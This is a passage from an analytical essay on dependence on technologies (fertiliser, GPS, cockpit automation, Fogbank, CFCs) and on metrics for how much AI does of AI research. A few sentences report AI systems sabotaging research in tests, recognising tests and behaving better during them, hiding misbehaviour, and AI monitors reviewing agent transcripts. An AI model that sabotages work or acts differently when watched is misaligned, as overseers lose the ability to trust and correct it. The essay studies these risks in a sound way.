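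Sri Lanka came close to running a withdrawal test in May 2021, when its government abruptly banned imports of all chemical fertilisers. The government cited health and the environment, but it was also severely short of foreign currency. Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023) used customs records and satellite images to trace the effects in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*. Fertiliser imports fell by more than 99% within four months. Rice yields fell by 32%, although farmers planted the same area. The government had also banned pesticides, so the missing fertiliser may not explain the whole drop.

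Ghose and colleagues then used a model of the economy to estimate the welfare loss, which averaged only 1.5% of income but was 4% to 8% for farmers. The loss is small when a country can buy rice from farmers abroad who still have fertiliser. If every country had banned fertiliser at once, none would have had rice to spare. By contrast, each of the laboratories competing for grants would suffer less if its rivals lost AI too. So an estimate of the harm from losing a technology has to specify who else loses it, and whether they are competitors or suppliers.

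*On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether organic fertiliser could have filled the gap. Sri Lanka's rice alone needs 66,000 to 89,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. All the country's cattle and buffalo manure, including manure from animals kept on open land, contains about 40,000 tonnes. None of the paper's scenarios supplied enough nitrogen for the four main crops, even with a gradual transition.

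Experts warned of this at the start, and even advocates of organic farming thought the change too abrupt. The government lifted the ban in November 2021, after reports of falling harvests and strong pressure from the plantation sector. By then importers could not obtain the bank guarantees they needed, and supplies improved only slowly in 2023, more than a year after the ban ended.

Losing one supplier is different from losing the technology. In 2026 war closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Gulf fertiliser. *Strait of Hormuz disruptions may boost food inflation* (Erkul and Seker, 2026) reported in June that five countries in the region had supplied 34% of the urea traded worldwide, and that the price of urea had risen by 55%. The strait was still closed in mid-September, but *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026), from the food policy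 institute IFPRI, described nitrogen markets as returning to pre-war levels. A lower price does not prove that farmers have enough fertiliser, since some may have stopped buying it, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization expected lower yields.

Countries also differ in how easily they can find substitutes. Rural 21, a magazine on rural development, estimates that 1.78 billion people rely on food grown with imported fertiliser or with fertiliser made from imported gas. In May, Semafor's *Growing fertilizer shortage risks global food crisis* reported that richer economies were considering stockpiles and domestic production, while poorer ones had little room to adapt.

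### Momentum and lock-in

The historian Thomas Hughes used the same ammonia industry to explain what he called technological momentum, the tendency of technologies to become harder to steer as they mature. While a technology is young, a society can decide fairly freely how to use it. Later, the factories, trained engineers, careers, regulations and customers that have built up around it create pressure to continue in the same direction.

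In a 1969 article on German hydrogenation, Hughes followed the engineers who had built huge high-pressure plants for ammonia during the First World War. After the war they needed a new use for their skills and equipment, so they turned to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. Cheap oil made the petrol uneconomic. Their company, by then part of IG Farben, had invested too much to give up, and in December 1933 it agreed with the new Nazi government on a guaranteed price for the petrol.

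Momentum describes such histories well but is a poor tool for prediction, because it has no unit of measurement and people can usually identify it only afterwards. Hughes himself thought that a big enough shock could redirect even a mature system. The idea still suggests watching for organisations that choose new projects because they suit the system already in place.

Economists have a more exact account of one part of this. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur imagined two technologies, A and B, that each become more useful as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Some naturally prefer A and the others prefer B. With *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> earlier users, a buyer who prefers A gets:

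*a* + *r*·*n*<sub>A</sub> from A, or *b* + *r*·*n*<sub>B</sub> from B

Here *a* is greater than *b*, and *r* is what each earlier user adds. She will choose B against her own taste if:

*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> > (*a* − *b*)/*r*

If a user's preference for A is worth 10 to her and each earlier user of a technology adds 1 to its value, she chooses B once it is more than 10 users ahead. From then on everyone chooses B, and its lead can only grow. Users who prefer B have a similar threshold for choosing A. The lead drifts at random until it crosses one of these thresholds, so one technology is certain to take the whole market. Chance determines which one, and it may not be the one that would have served people best.

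Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) contains the most famous example of this idea. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, and their training gave offices a reason to buy more of them. David believed that the rival Dvorak layout, patented in the 1930s, was faster, and cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days.

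*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputed the keyboard example. They found that the Navy study was badly controlled and possibly run by August Dvorak, who stood to gain from it. A government study in 1956 had found no case for retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis later argued more generally that history may determine which technology we use without making us worse off, and that a choice that looks bad now may have been the best one available given what people knew at the time. They counted only a known and avoidable mistake as a market failure, and argued that such mistakes should be rare because anyone who can move people to something much better can profit from doing so.

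Their objection is a strong one against the claim that people are stuck with inferior products. If a firm's AI supplier falls well behind, rival suppliers have good reason to pay the firm's switching costs. But people can also depend on a product because it is superior. Many people could not do without synthetic fertiliser because it is better than any alternative. Firms also have little financial incentive to maintain a fallback way of working, since it earns nothing in normal years and much of its benefit in a bad year goes to others.

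### Satellite navigation and timing

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an example of this. Its satellites broadcast time signals that receivers use to calculate their position. Telephone networks and power grids also use the signals to synchronise their equipment. In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System* (2019), the research institute RTI International estimated that an outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. A thirty-day outage could cost 50% more during the planting season, when farmers use GPS to steer their machinery.

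Experts estimated the figure for something that has never happened, and as a daily average it doesn't show how the harm would develop. Many networks have local clocks that keep good time for a while. Their users might notice little on the first day and a great deal in the second week, so a short test would miss the later harm.

The United States had a partial backup for GPS, a network of radio transmitters on land called Loran-C. A government study warned in 2001 that transport was becoming vulnerable to the loss of GPS. The Coast Guard nevertheless switched Loran-C off in 2010, which the government expected to save $190 million over five years, or $38 million a year. If an upgraded version had cost the same to run and prevented half the loss from a thirty-day outage, or about $15 billion, it would have paid for itself if such an outage happened once in 400 years. The one-half figure is invented,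 and upgrading would have cost extra, but the decision looks hard to defend unless officials thought a long outage was practically impossible.

In January 2016 an error made while retiring a GPS satellite put the broadcast time off by about 13 microseconds, and telecommunications equipment raised alarms for hours. In 2018 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years if money was available, but the deadline passed without one. The department tested eleven technologies and concluded that no single one could replace everything GPS did. Britain stopped most of its improved Loran service at the end of 2015, and in 2023 its government proposed building a new one.

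Satellite navigation receivers can use the European, Russian and Chinese systems as well as GPS. These are good substitutes if GPS alone fails, but much worse ones during jamming or a severe solar storm, because all four systems send weak signals from space on similar frequencies. Counting the available suppliers would therefore overstate how safe users are.

### Bainbridge and the automated cockpit

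Most of the dependence on fertiliser and GPS comes from increased need. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how automation can also take away people's ability to do a task themselves. It considers chemical plants and similar processes where a computer runs normal operations and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong.

Automation leaves the operator to handle the hardest moments but removes the routine work that would have prepared him for them. His manual skills decline without use. He also loses knowledge, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. When he has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so he needs more skill than usual. He also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators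 would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which nobody can do in an emergency.

Having an operator watch the computer does not solve this. People can pay attention for only about half an hour to a screen where almost nothing happens. If the computer makes decisions faster and on more information than a person could, the operator cannot check them as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

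Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A test of the current staff could therefore find them competent only a few years before the plant ran out of competent people. She also suggested that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they rarely practise on real problems, which means that dependence can grow even while a plant's safety record is good.

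Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She also argued that a computer's failures should be obvious. Where people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should work at a speed and by methods they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Nobody should build a process if it can fail too fast for a person to respond, no reliable automatic response exists, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

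Airline pilots are the best-studied test of her argument. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even in pilots who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

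*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, is less reassuring about hand control. In this study, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. The two studies are compatible if hand skills decline slowly from a high level. The sixteen pilots in the other study could then still perform acceptably, while a larger sample revealed the differences. Both studies suggest that a firm might miss a loss of skill if it tests its engineers only on writing code, and not on working out what has gone wrong.

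In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that they could have kept flying. All 228 people aboard died. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The advice set no minimum number of hours. Three years later, the inspector general of the Department of Transportation reported that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

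The rules on training are stricter. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall, cope with unreliable speed readings, and fly departures and arrivals by hand. In 2022 the FAA expanded its guidance on manual flying, but left it advisory. Aviation is probably the most favourable setting for such measures because it has licensed staff, good simulators and public investigations, yet the regulator still took decades to get this far. But airlines have kept both automation and a very good safety record, so a profession can depend on a technology for normal work and still maintain a usable fallback.

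### Relearning how to make nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons design shows how hard it can be to recover an ability after people stop using it, although the weapons laboratories did not hand their knowledge over to a machine. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that people could partly lose the ability to design such weapons even if every document survived, because much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down.

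MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty weapons designers, who described years of apprenticeship in judging which calculations to trust. They also examined the early bomb programmes. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the first bombs, but Britain still took more than five years to build its own. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945 and tested a copy in 1949. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that these programmes should have been much quicker if instructions were enough.

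Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which explains part of the delay. An American experiment in the 1960s also counts against a strong version of the argument. The Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. But they never had to build it, and when they wanted to run an experiment, experienced staff told them what the result would be. Able people can evidently recover the physics from books, but making a bomb is harder.

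The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making Fogbank, a classified material in some American warheads, around 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed more Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Production problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by at least a year, to 2008.

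Better records would not have been enough. According to a 2009 account from Los Alamos, the new team followed the old process and still got an inconsistent product. They eventually found that the material needed a certain impurity, which the original supply had contained and a modern purification step removed. The original workers never knew the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded it or taught anyone about it. The agency had made the material without understanding why the process worked, and this did no harm until somebody changed the process.

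### How the world gave up ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, clean circuit boards, make foam and propel sprays from cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and tightened it several times. Apart from a few exempt uses, richer countries stopped making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

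People could stop using CFCs because they needed the cooling and cleaning that CFCs provided, not the chemicals themselves. Governments and firms could find replacements one use at a time. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or changed how they soldered circuit boards so that the boards needed no cleaning. Where no replacement was ready, governments allowed more time. For example, American patients could buy CFC inhalers for asthma until the end of 2013.

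The treaty also kept those who gave up CFCs from falling behind their competitors. It bound the competitors too, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and some expected to profit from the substitutes. DuPont, the largest, had resisted regulation for years before it announced in 1988 that it would stop production. Scientists could check compliance independently by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other scientists soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

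Many of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well. The world still depended on refrigeration and had only changed the chemicals it used, which resembles replacing a faulty AI model much more than giving up AI.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

| Case | What people could not do without it | Time to substitute | First signal | Who acted |
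|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser in Sri Lanka | Grow about a third of the rice crop | No adequate domestic source | Experts' warnings in 2021 | Government, after seven months |
| GPS | Keep some networks, ports and farms running normally | Years for a ground network | Government study in 2001 | Congress in 2018, without result by its deadline |
| Cockpit automation | Cope reliably with some failures | Unmeasured; practice helps | Handling errors and accidents | FAA, mostly with advice |
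| Fogbank | Refurbish a warhead on schedule | Several years | Failed production | The weapons agency, after the loss |
| CFCs | Cool, clean and make foam as cheaply | About a decade | Prediction in 1974 | Governments from 1987 |

The five well-known cases show that warnings alone achieve little. Sri Lanka's experts and the GPS study both provided a leading indicator, a sign that appears before the harm, but neither prevented the decision that followed. The ozone warning worked better, but only after scientists had measurements that industry could not easily dispute and firms had something else to sell. These cases cannot show how often dependence ends badly, because people rarely write histories of technologies they gave up without trouble.

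The problem with manure should also arise with AI, since a company may count a second AI system as its fallback even though that system learned from the first one's output. The weakness shared by the satellite systems should arise too, as should the automated plants' reliance on an older generation's skill, and none of these problems depends on AI being unlike other technologies.

AI differs from these earlier technologies first in that people may need it to develop its replacement. Engineers could build a new Loran without GPS, and chemists could look for alternatives to CFCs without using CFCs. If AI takes over research itself, an organisation that loses it also loses the means of finding a replacement. It would have to train researchers before they could start looking, which would add to the delay. The extreme case is the automation of AI research, where a company that withdraws a faulty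 model would want to develop a better one quickly, but the withdrawn model may have been doing much of that work.

AI can also spread faster than earlier technologies. Synthetic nitrogen took most of the twentieth century to reach a 44% share, because people had to build plants, breed new crops and raise larger families. A software company can give an AI system to all its engineers in a day. Governments took thirteen years to get from a theory about ozone to a treaty, and they would have much less time to respond to AI. One advantage of fast adoption is that the people who know the old methods are still there. Because commitments can rise within a year while a generation of experts takes decades to retire, early dependence on AI is more likely to come from increased need than from lost ability.

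AI also differs in ways that make dependence easier to reverse. An organisation that keeps a copy of an older model can restore it exactly, whereas Y-12 could not bring back its retired workers. AI systems might also help people relearn skills by explaining old code, setting exercises, or recording how experts work before they leave. An organisation that had lost one AI system could use another to retrain its staff in months instead of years. Nobody has shown this at scale, and it would not help if the organisation had to stop using all its AI systems because they shared a fault.

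Fogbank suggests a further limit. An AI tutor in the 1980s could have recorded everything the workers knew, and the record would still have lacked the impurity. Somebody had to run the process again and find out why it failed. An organisation that wants to be able to return to an old process of this kind has to repeat it from time to time, while the people who can interpret a failure are still there.

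## Measuring how much of the research AI does

An assessor can start checking whether an organisation depends on AI by measuring how much of its work AI does. If the share is high, the organisation is exposed, because people would have to take over that work or drop it if the AI stopped. It may still not be dependent, since it may have people who can do the work, or no commitments that require it. An organisation can also depend on AI that does little of its work. The chemical plant described earlier consults an AI system only once a month but could not manage without it.

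Measuring AI's share of the research is still a good place to start, because companies already hold much of the data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that develop AI, based on experiments, staff surveys, and records of daily work and of how the company is organised. Chan and colleagues designed the metrics to show how far automation has gone and how it affects the pace of AI progress and people's oversight of it. Detecting dependence was not their purpose, so using the metrics for that takes some interpretation.

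### Experiments on AI systems

The simplest of the five experimental metrics is an AI system's score on research tasks, such as replicating a published paper. Companies already publish many of these scores. But test tasks leave out the unclear goals and slow feedback of real research, and the answers may have leaked into the AI's training data. The scores are a leading indicator of automation because they show what AI could do before anyone uses it for the work.

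A more informative experiment gives the same tasks to AI systems alone, to people alone, and to people working with AI. It costs more because the company has to recruit skilled participants, and results are hard to compare over time because the participants differ. The group working without AI is the most useful for assessing dependence, because none of the other 13 metrics directly measures what people can do unaided.

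The other three experiments are less relevant to dependence. One counts how often a company's safeguards catch an AI system that testers have told to sabotage research. Another measures how prone AI systems are to misbehave, though some systems can recognise a test and behave better during it. The last tracks how much the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls each year, but it may fall for reasons unrelated to automation.

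### Surveys and records of daily work

Companies can easily ask researchers how much AI speeds up each kind of task. Chan and colleagues warn that people may overrate a new tool and underrate it once they are used to it. They also note that researchers may not report a gain on a task they no longer consider part of their job. Missing those gains is a serious problem for detecting dependence, because those are the tasks people are most likely to forget how to do.

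Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it assessed the risks of automated research in February 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers. It added that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

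A different survey covers high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run, how to divide computing power among teams, and whether to release a model. For each decision, staff would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how they oversaw it. Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate. Companies could add the questions to their existing approval forms, but they would first have to define which decisions count. The answers are subjective, and researchers may understate the AI's part to protect their reputations. Companies would also be reluctant to publish the answers because they reveal strategy.

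An AI-drafted memo is easy to do without. A long run of AI recommendations that nobody changed is more worrying, because the people who approve them may have stopped forming their own views. The advice may also have been good. To help distinguish these cases, an assessor could also ask the approvers whether they could have made each decision by the same date without AI.

How researchers spend their time is harder to misreport. Software would sort what is on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing an AI system and reviewing its output, and the company would publish the average share of time spent on each. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately feasible, since someone has to write the software and settle the privacy questions. The software would not capture the thinking people do away from a screen or how much mental effort a task takes. The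 shares could also shift because the company changed its priorities.

Of the 14 metrics, the hours people spend on a task come closest to recording how much they practice it. If a team's engineers go from spending twelve hours a week tracing faults by hand to half an hour, Bainbridge's argument implies that they will get worse at it, even if they would still pass a test today. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics lag behind automation. But skills take time to fade after automation, so a lagging metric can still give early warning of their loss.

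The two remaining metrics on daily work concern oversight. A company can count the defects in a random sample of AI-produced code and analyses, and compare work that people reviewed with work they did not. It can also count incidents in which AI systems tried to undermine real research. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of both as low to moderate. People may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and misbehaviour that an AI system hides would not be counted.

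### Headcount, permissions and computing power

Personnel departments already know how many researchers a company employs, at what seniority and in which teams. Chan and colleagues would add a measure of how unevenly performance is spread, which is harder to standardise. They expect automation to reduce headcount eventually, but not steadily. While some research steps still need people, AI can make each person more valuable, so a company may hire more researchers as it automates. Funding and the labour market also affect hiring.

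In measuring dependence, the number of people who could take a particular task back from AI matters more than total headcount. Seniority also matters, because a company that stops hiring beginners will run short of experts later. In July 2026, The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reported from a research conference that internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. Hiring records broken down by seniority would be much better evidence than one researcher's preference.

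A permission list states which actions AI systems may take and what human approval each one needs. It might cover changing the code of a live product, starting a training run, releasing a model or opening sensitive data. Chan and colleagues consider such a list moderately to highly feasible, since companies that use AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) have to make these choices anyway. But the list may not match practice, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. It also doesn't show how reliable the AI is, and a very reliable system may need less review.

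The list of permissions is useful for judging dependence because it shows where a partial remedy might be possible. For each permission, an assessor can ask what would happen if the company revoked it tomorrow. If nobody at the company knows how to do the work without AI, the company depends on AI for that work, which the percentage of research done by AI would not have shown.

A company can also record how it divides its computing power among training models, serving customers and running AI systems for its own staff. A growing share for its own staff suggests more automation. Chan and colleagues think companies could produce these figures fairly easily but would guard them closely.

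### How prices can look like automation

The last of the 14 metrics is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = (computing costs for research ÷ total research spending) × 100

If AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to computing. Chan and colleagues rate measuring computing's share of spending as highly feasible, since companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes. But they point out that the share also changes when prices change.

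Suppose a laboratory's only annual costs are 60 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour and 160 researchers at $500,000 each. The table shows four ways its position could change.

| Situation | Chip-hours (millions) | Price per hour | Researchers | Pay | Capital share | Share at the original prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | $2.00 | 160 | $500,000 | 60% | 60% |
| AI takes over 40 jobs | 72 | $2.00 | 120 | $500,000 | 71% | 71% |
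| Chips cost more | 60 | $3.20 | 160 | $500,000 | 71% | 60% |
| Pay falls | 60 | $2.00 | 160 | $312,500 | 71% | 60% |
| AI takes over 40 jobs and chips get cheaper | 72 | $1.25 | 120 | $500,000 | 60% | 71% |

A rise in chip prices can produce the same capital share as replacing a quarter of the researchers. A fall in chip prices or a large pay rise for the remaining researchers can hide that replacement completely. This is a practical problem, since Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested in May 2026 that computing prices might be rising.

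Valuing chips and staff at the original prices, as in the last column, removes this error, but others remain. If the laboratory kept all 160 researchers and used the extra 12 million chip-hours for a bigger training run, its capital share at the original prices would still rise to 64% without any automation. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the capital share together with the record of how the company uses its computing power. Neither measure would show whether the laboratory could hire the 40 researchers back.

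### What the AI companies report

The measure companies publish most often is the share of code that AI writes. Google's parent company said in early 2026 that AI generated 50% of new code at Google, a figure that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May.

Neither percentage shows how much faster research has become. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's capacity to review code is now what holds Anthropic back. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which says how much a whole process gains when one part speeds up. If that part used to take a fraction *p* of the time and now runs *s* times as fast, then:

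overall speed-up = 1/[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

If writing code took 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.56 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.67 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much more a company needs AI, because that need comes from the overall pace of research, which is what the company can make promises about. The share also doesn't show whether anyone understands the code. An assessor would have to test that by asking people to explain it.

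Other measures try to cover the whole of AI research. In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. O*NET is a database of American jobs and their tasks. Epoch AI rates how far AI automates each research task on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Name | Who does the work |
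|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do everything |
| 1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
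| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that a list of today's human tasks could miss the point if AI systems eventually do research in a completely different way.

Anthropic adopted this scale in September 2026 for an index of its own research. Claude had reached the "leads" level for about a quarter of that work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this figure was for August, up from below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

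*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories in its most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks and that no standard method exists.

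The jump from below 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much the work changed. The index counts tasks that reach level 4, so if many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to it at once. Publishing the share of tasks at every level each month would show whether this happened.

More importantly, the scale measures who does the work while the AI is available, not whether people could do it without the AI. Claude might lead the writing of a weekly status report that any employee could take over immediately. It might only assist with tuning the software that runs a computing cluster, but employees might be unable to do that work without it. The status report would score higher even though the cluster work would depend more on Claude.

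Anthropic's monitoring figures are better evidence about dependence. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One AI monitor checks every action in advance. Another reviews past activity and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. If a person needed ten minutes for each flagged transcript, reading them all would take more than 400 full-time staff, who would still need some way to find those transcripts. So Anthropic could not replace its monitors with people while the agents keep running. If it stopped the agents too, most of the need for monitoring would disappear, so an assessor has to specify which systems stop.

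OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may run for eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or finish in one hour something that would take a person eight.

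OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

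These interventions suggest that researchers still follow the work closely enough to correct it. If they intervene less often, either the agents have improved or the researchers have stopped checking, and the intervention rate alone cannot show which. Counting defects in a sample of finished work would help, since defects should become rarer if the agents have improved.

The most direct sign of dependence in OpenAI's report is anecdotal. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance has dropped in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal help channel have also fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. Researchers now take these problems to coding agents instead, so the human help they would need in an AI outage is disappearing. For now, the team that stopped could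 restart its office hours quickly, because the people who ran them have only moved to other work.

All these figures come from the companies they describe, and they can't be used to rank the companies because they measure different things. Google and Anthropic report shares of code, Anthropic's index reports a share of research work, and OpenAI reports running time and interventions. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar metrics using a public method, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Companies also have reasons to distort the figures. Chan and colleagues worry that companies may understate automation for fear of government intervention, while a company seeking investors may prefer to overstate it.

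METR has made a partial outside check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.) Anthropic redacted much of the report, and one of its founders acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. The estimate measures speed, so it would indicate a greater need for AI only if Anthropic or its customers had come to require the faster pace.

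### Other sciences and engineering

Outside the AI companies, there is much less data, and most of it concerns software. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools every day. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, says its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but that average covers only people who chose the product. To see how people use the tool, Anthropic also analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but the number of sessions doesn't show what share of their work the tool does.

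Hao and colleagues' count of natural science papers that use AI is broad but crude, because it records only whether a paper used AI, not how much of the work AI did. A paper counts the same whether AI sorted one batch of images or planned the whole study.

Studies that compare many occupations mostly measure what AI could do. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers on text-based tasks in their own occupations, drawn from a set of over 3,000 tasks. They found little evidence that AI's abilities surge suddenly in a few tasks at a time. Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026 uses real conversations with Claude to estimate how much of each job Claude can perform, and its estimates are high for data entry keyers and database architects. Neither study shows how much of an engineering firm's work AI does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*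 says more broadly that the data systems needed to track AI's effects are struggling to keep up.

An assessor of a structural engineering firm would therefore have to collect the data. She could list the firm's tasks, as Epoch AI did for AI research, and have two engineers rate each one independently to see how much their ratings differ. She should also record who last did each task without AI, and when. A level 4 task that three people did without AI last month is much less concerning than a level 2 task that nobody has done without it since 2024.

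## Testing whether people can still do the work without AI

An engineer who did a task without AI last month can presumably still do it, but she may now take twice as long as she used to or miss faults she would once have caught. To find out, an assessor has to take the AI away, give people realistic work and compare the results with what they could do before. This test can show whether people have lost ability, but not whether the work now requires AI more than it used to.

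### Choosing and scoring the tasks

People's performance with AI is a poor guide to their performance without it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors and decides how much practice to give its staff. With the least accurate of three checkers, the staff and the checker together catch 86.8% of errors, and with the most accurate they catch 99.3%. But the most accurate checker makes practice less worthwhile, so the organisation stops providing it. When that checker fails, the staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff who had the least accurate checker. An assessor who saw only the assisted scores would wrongly conclude that the staff with the least accurate checker were weaker. These results are simulated, and the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points after ten periods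 of retraining.

The test should use tasks that people would have to take over if the AI stopped. For a software team, that probably means tracing a fault in unfamiliar code more than writing new code. The airline pilots described earlier similarly had more trouble with diagnosis than with flying by hand. Gan and Gan recommend using cases that the staff have not seen and that independent experts have already judged. If real errors are too rare, the assessor can plant some.

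*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Novice programmers had 90 minutes to build an application for scheduling university courses. The experimenter then switched off their AI tools, introduced a timing fault into the enrolment code, and gave them 30 minutes to find and repair it.

Scores should also take account of false alarms. Suppose one engineer flags 50% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones, while another flags 79% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones. The second catches more faults, but perhaps only because she flags more of everything. A standard measure called *d*′ corrects for this:

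*d*′ = *z*(share of faulty changes flagged) − *z*(share of sound changes flagged)

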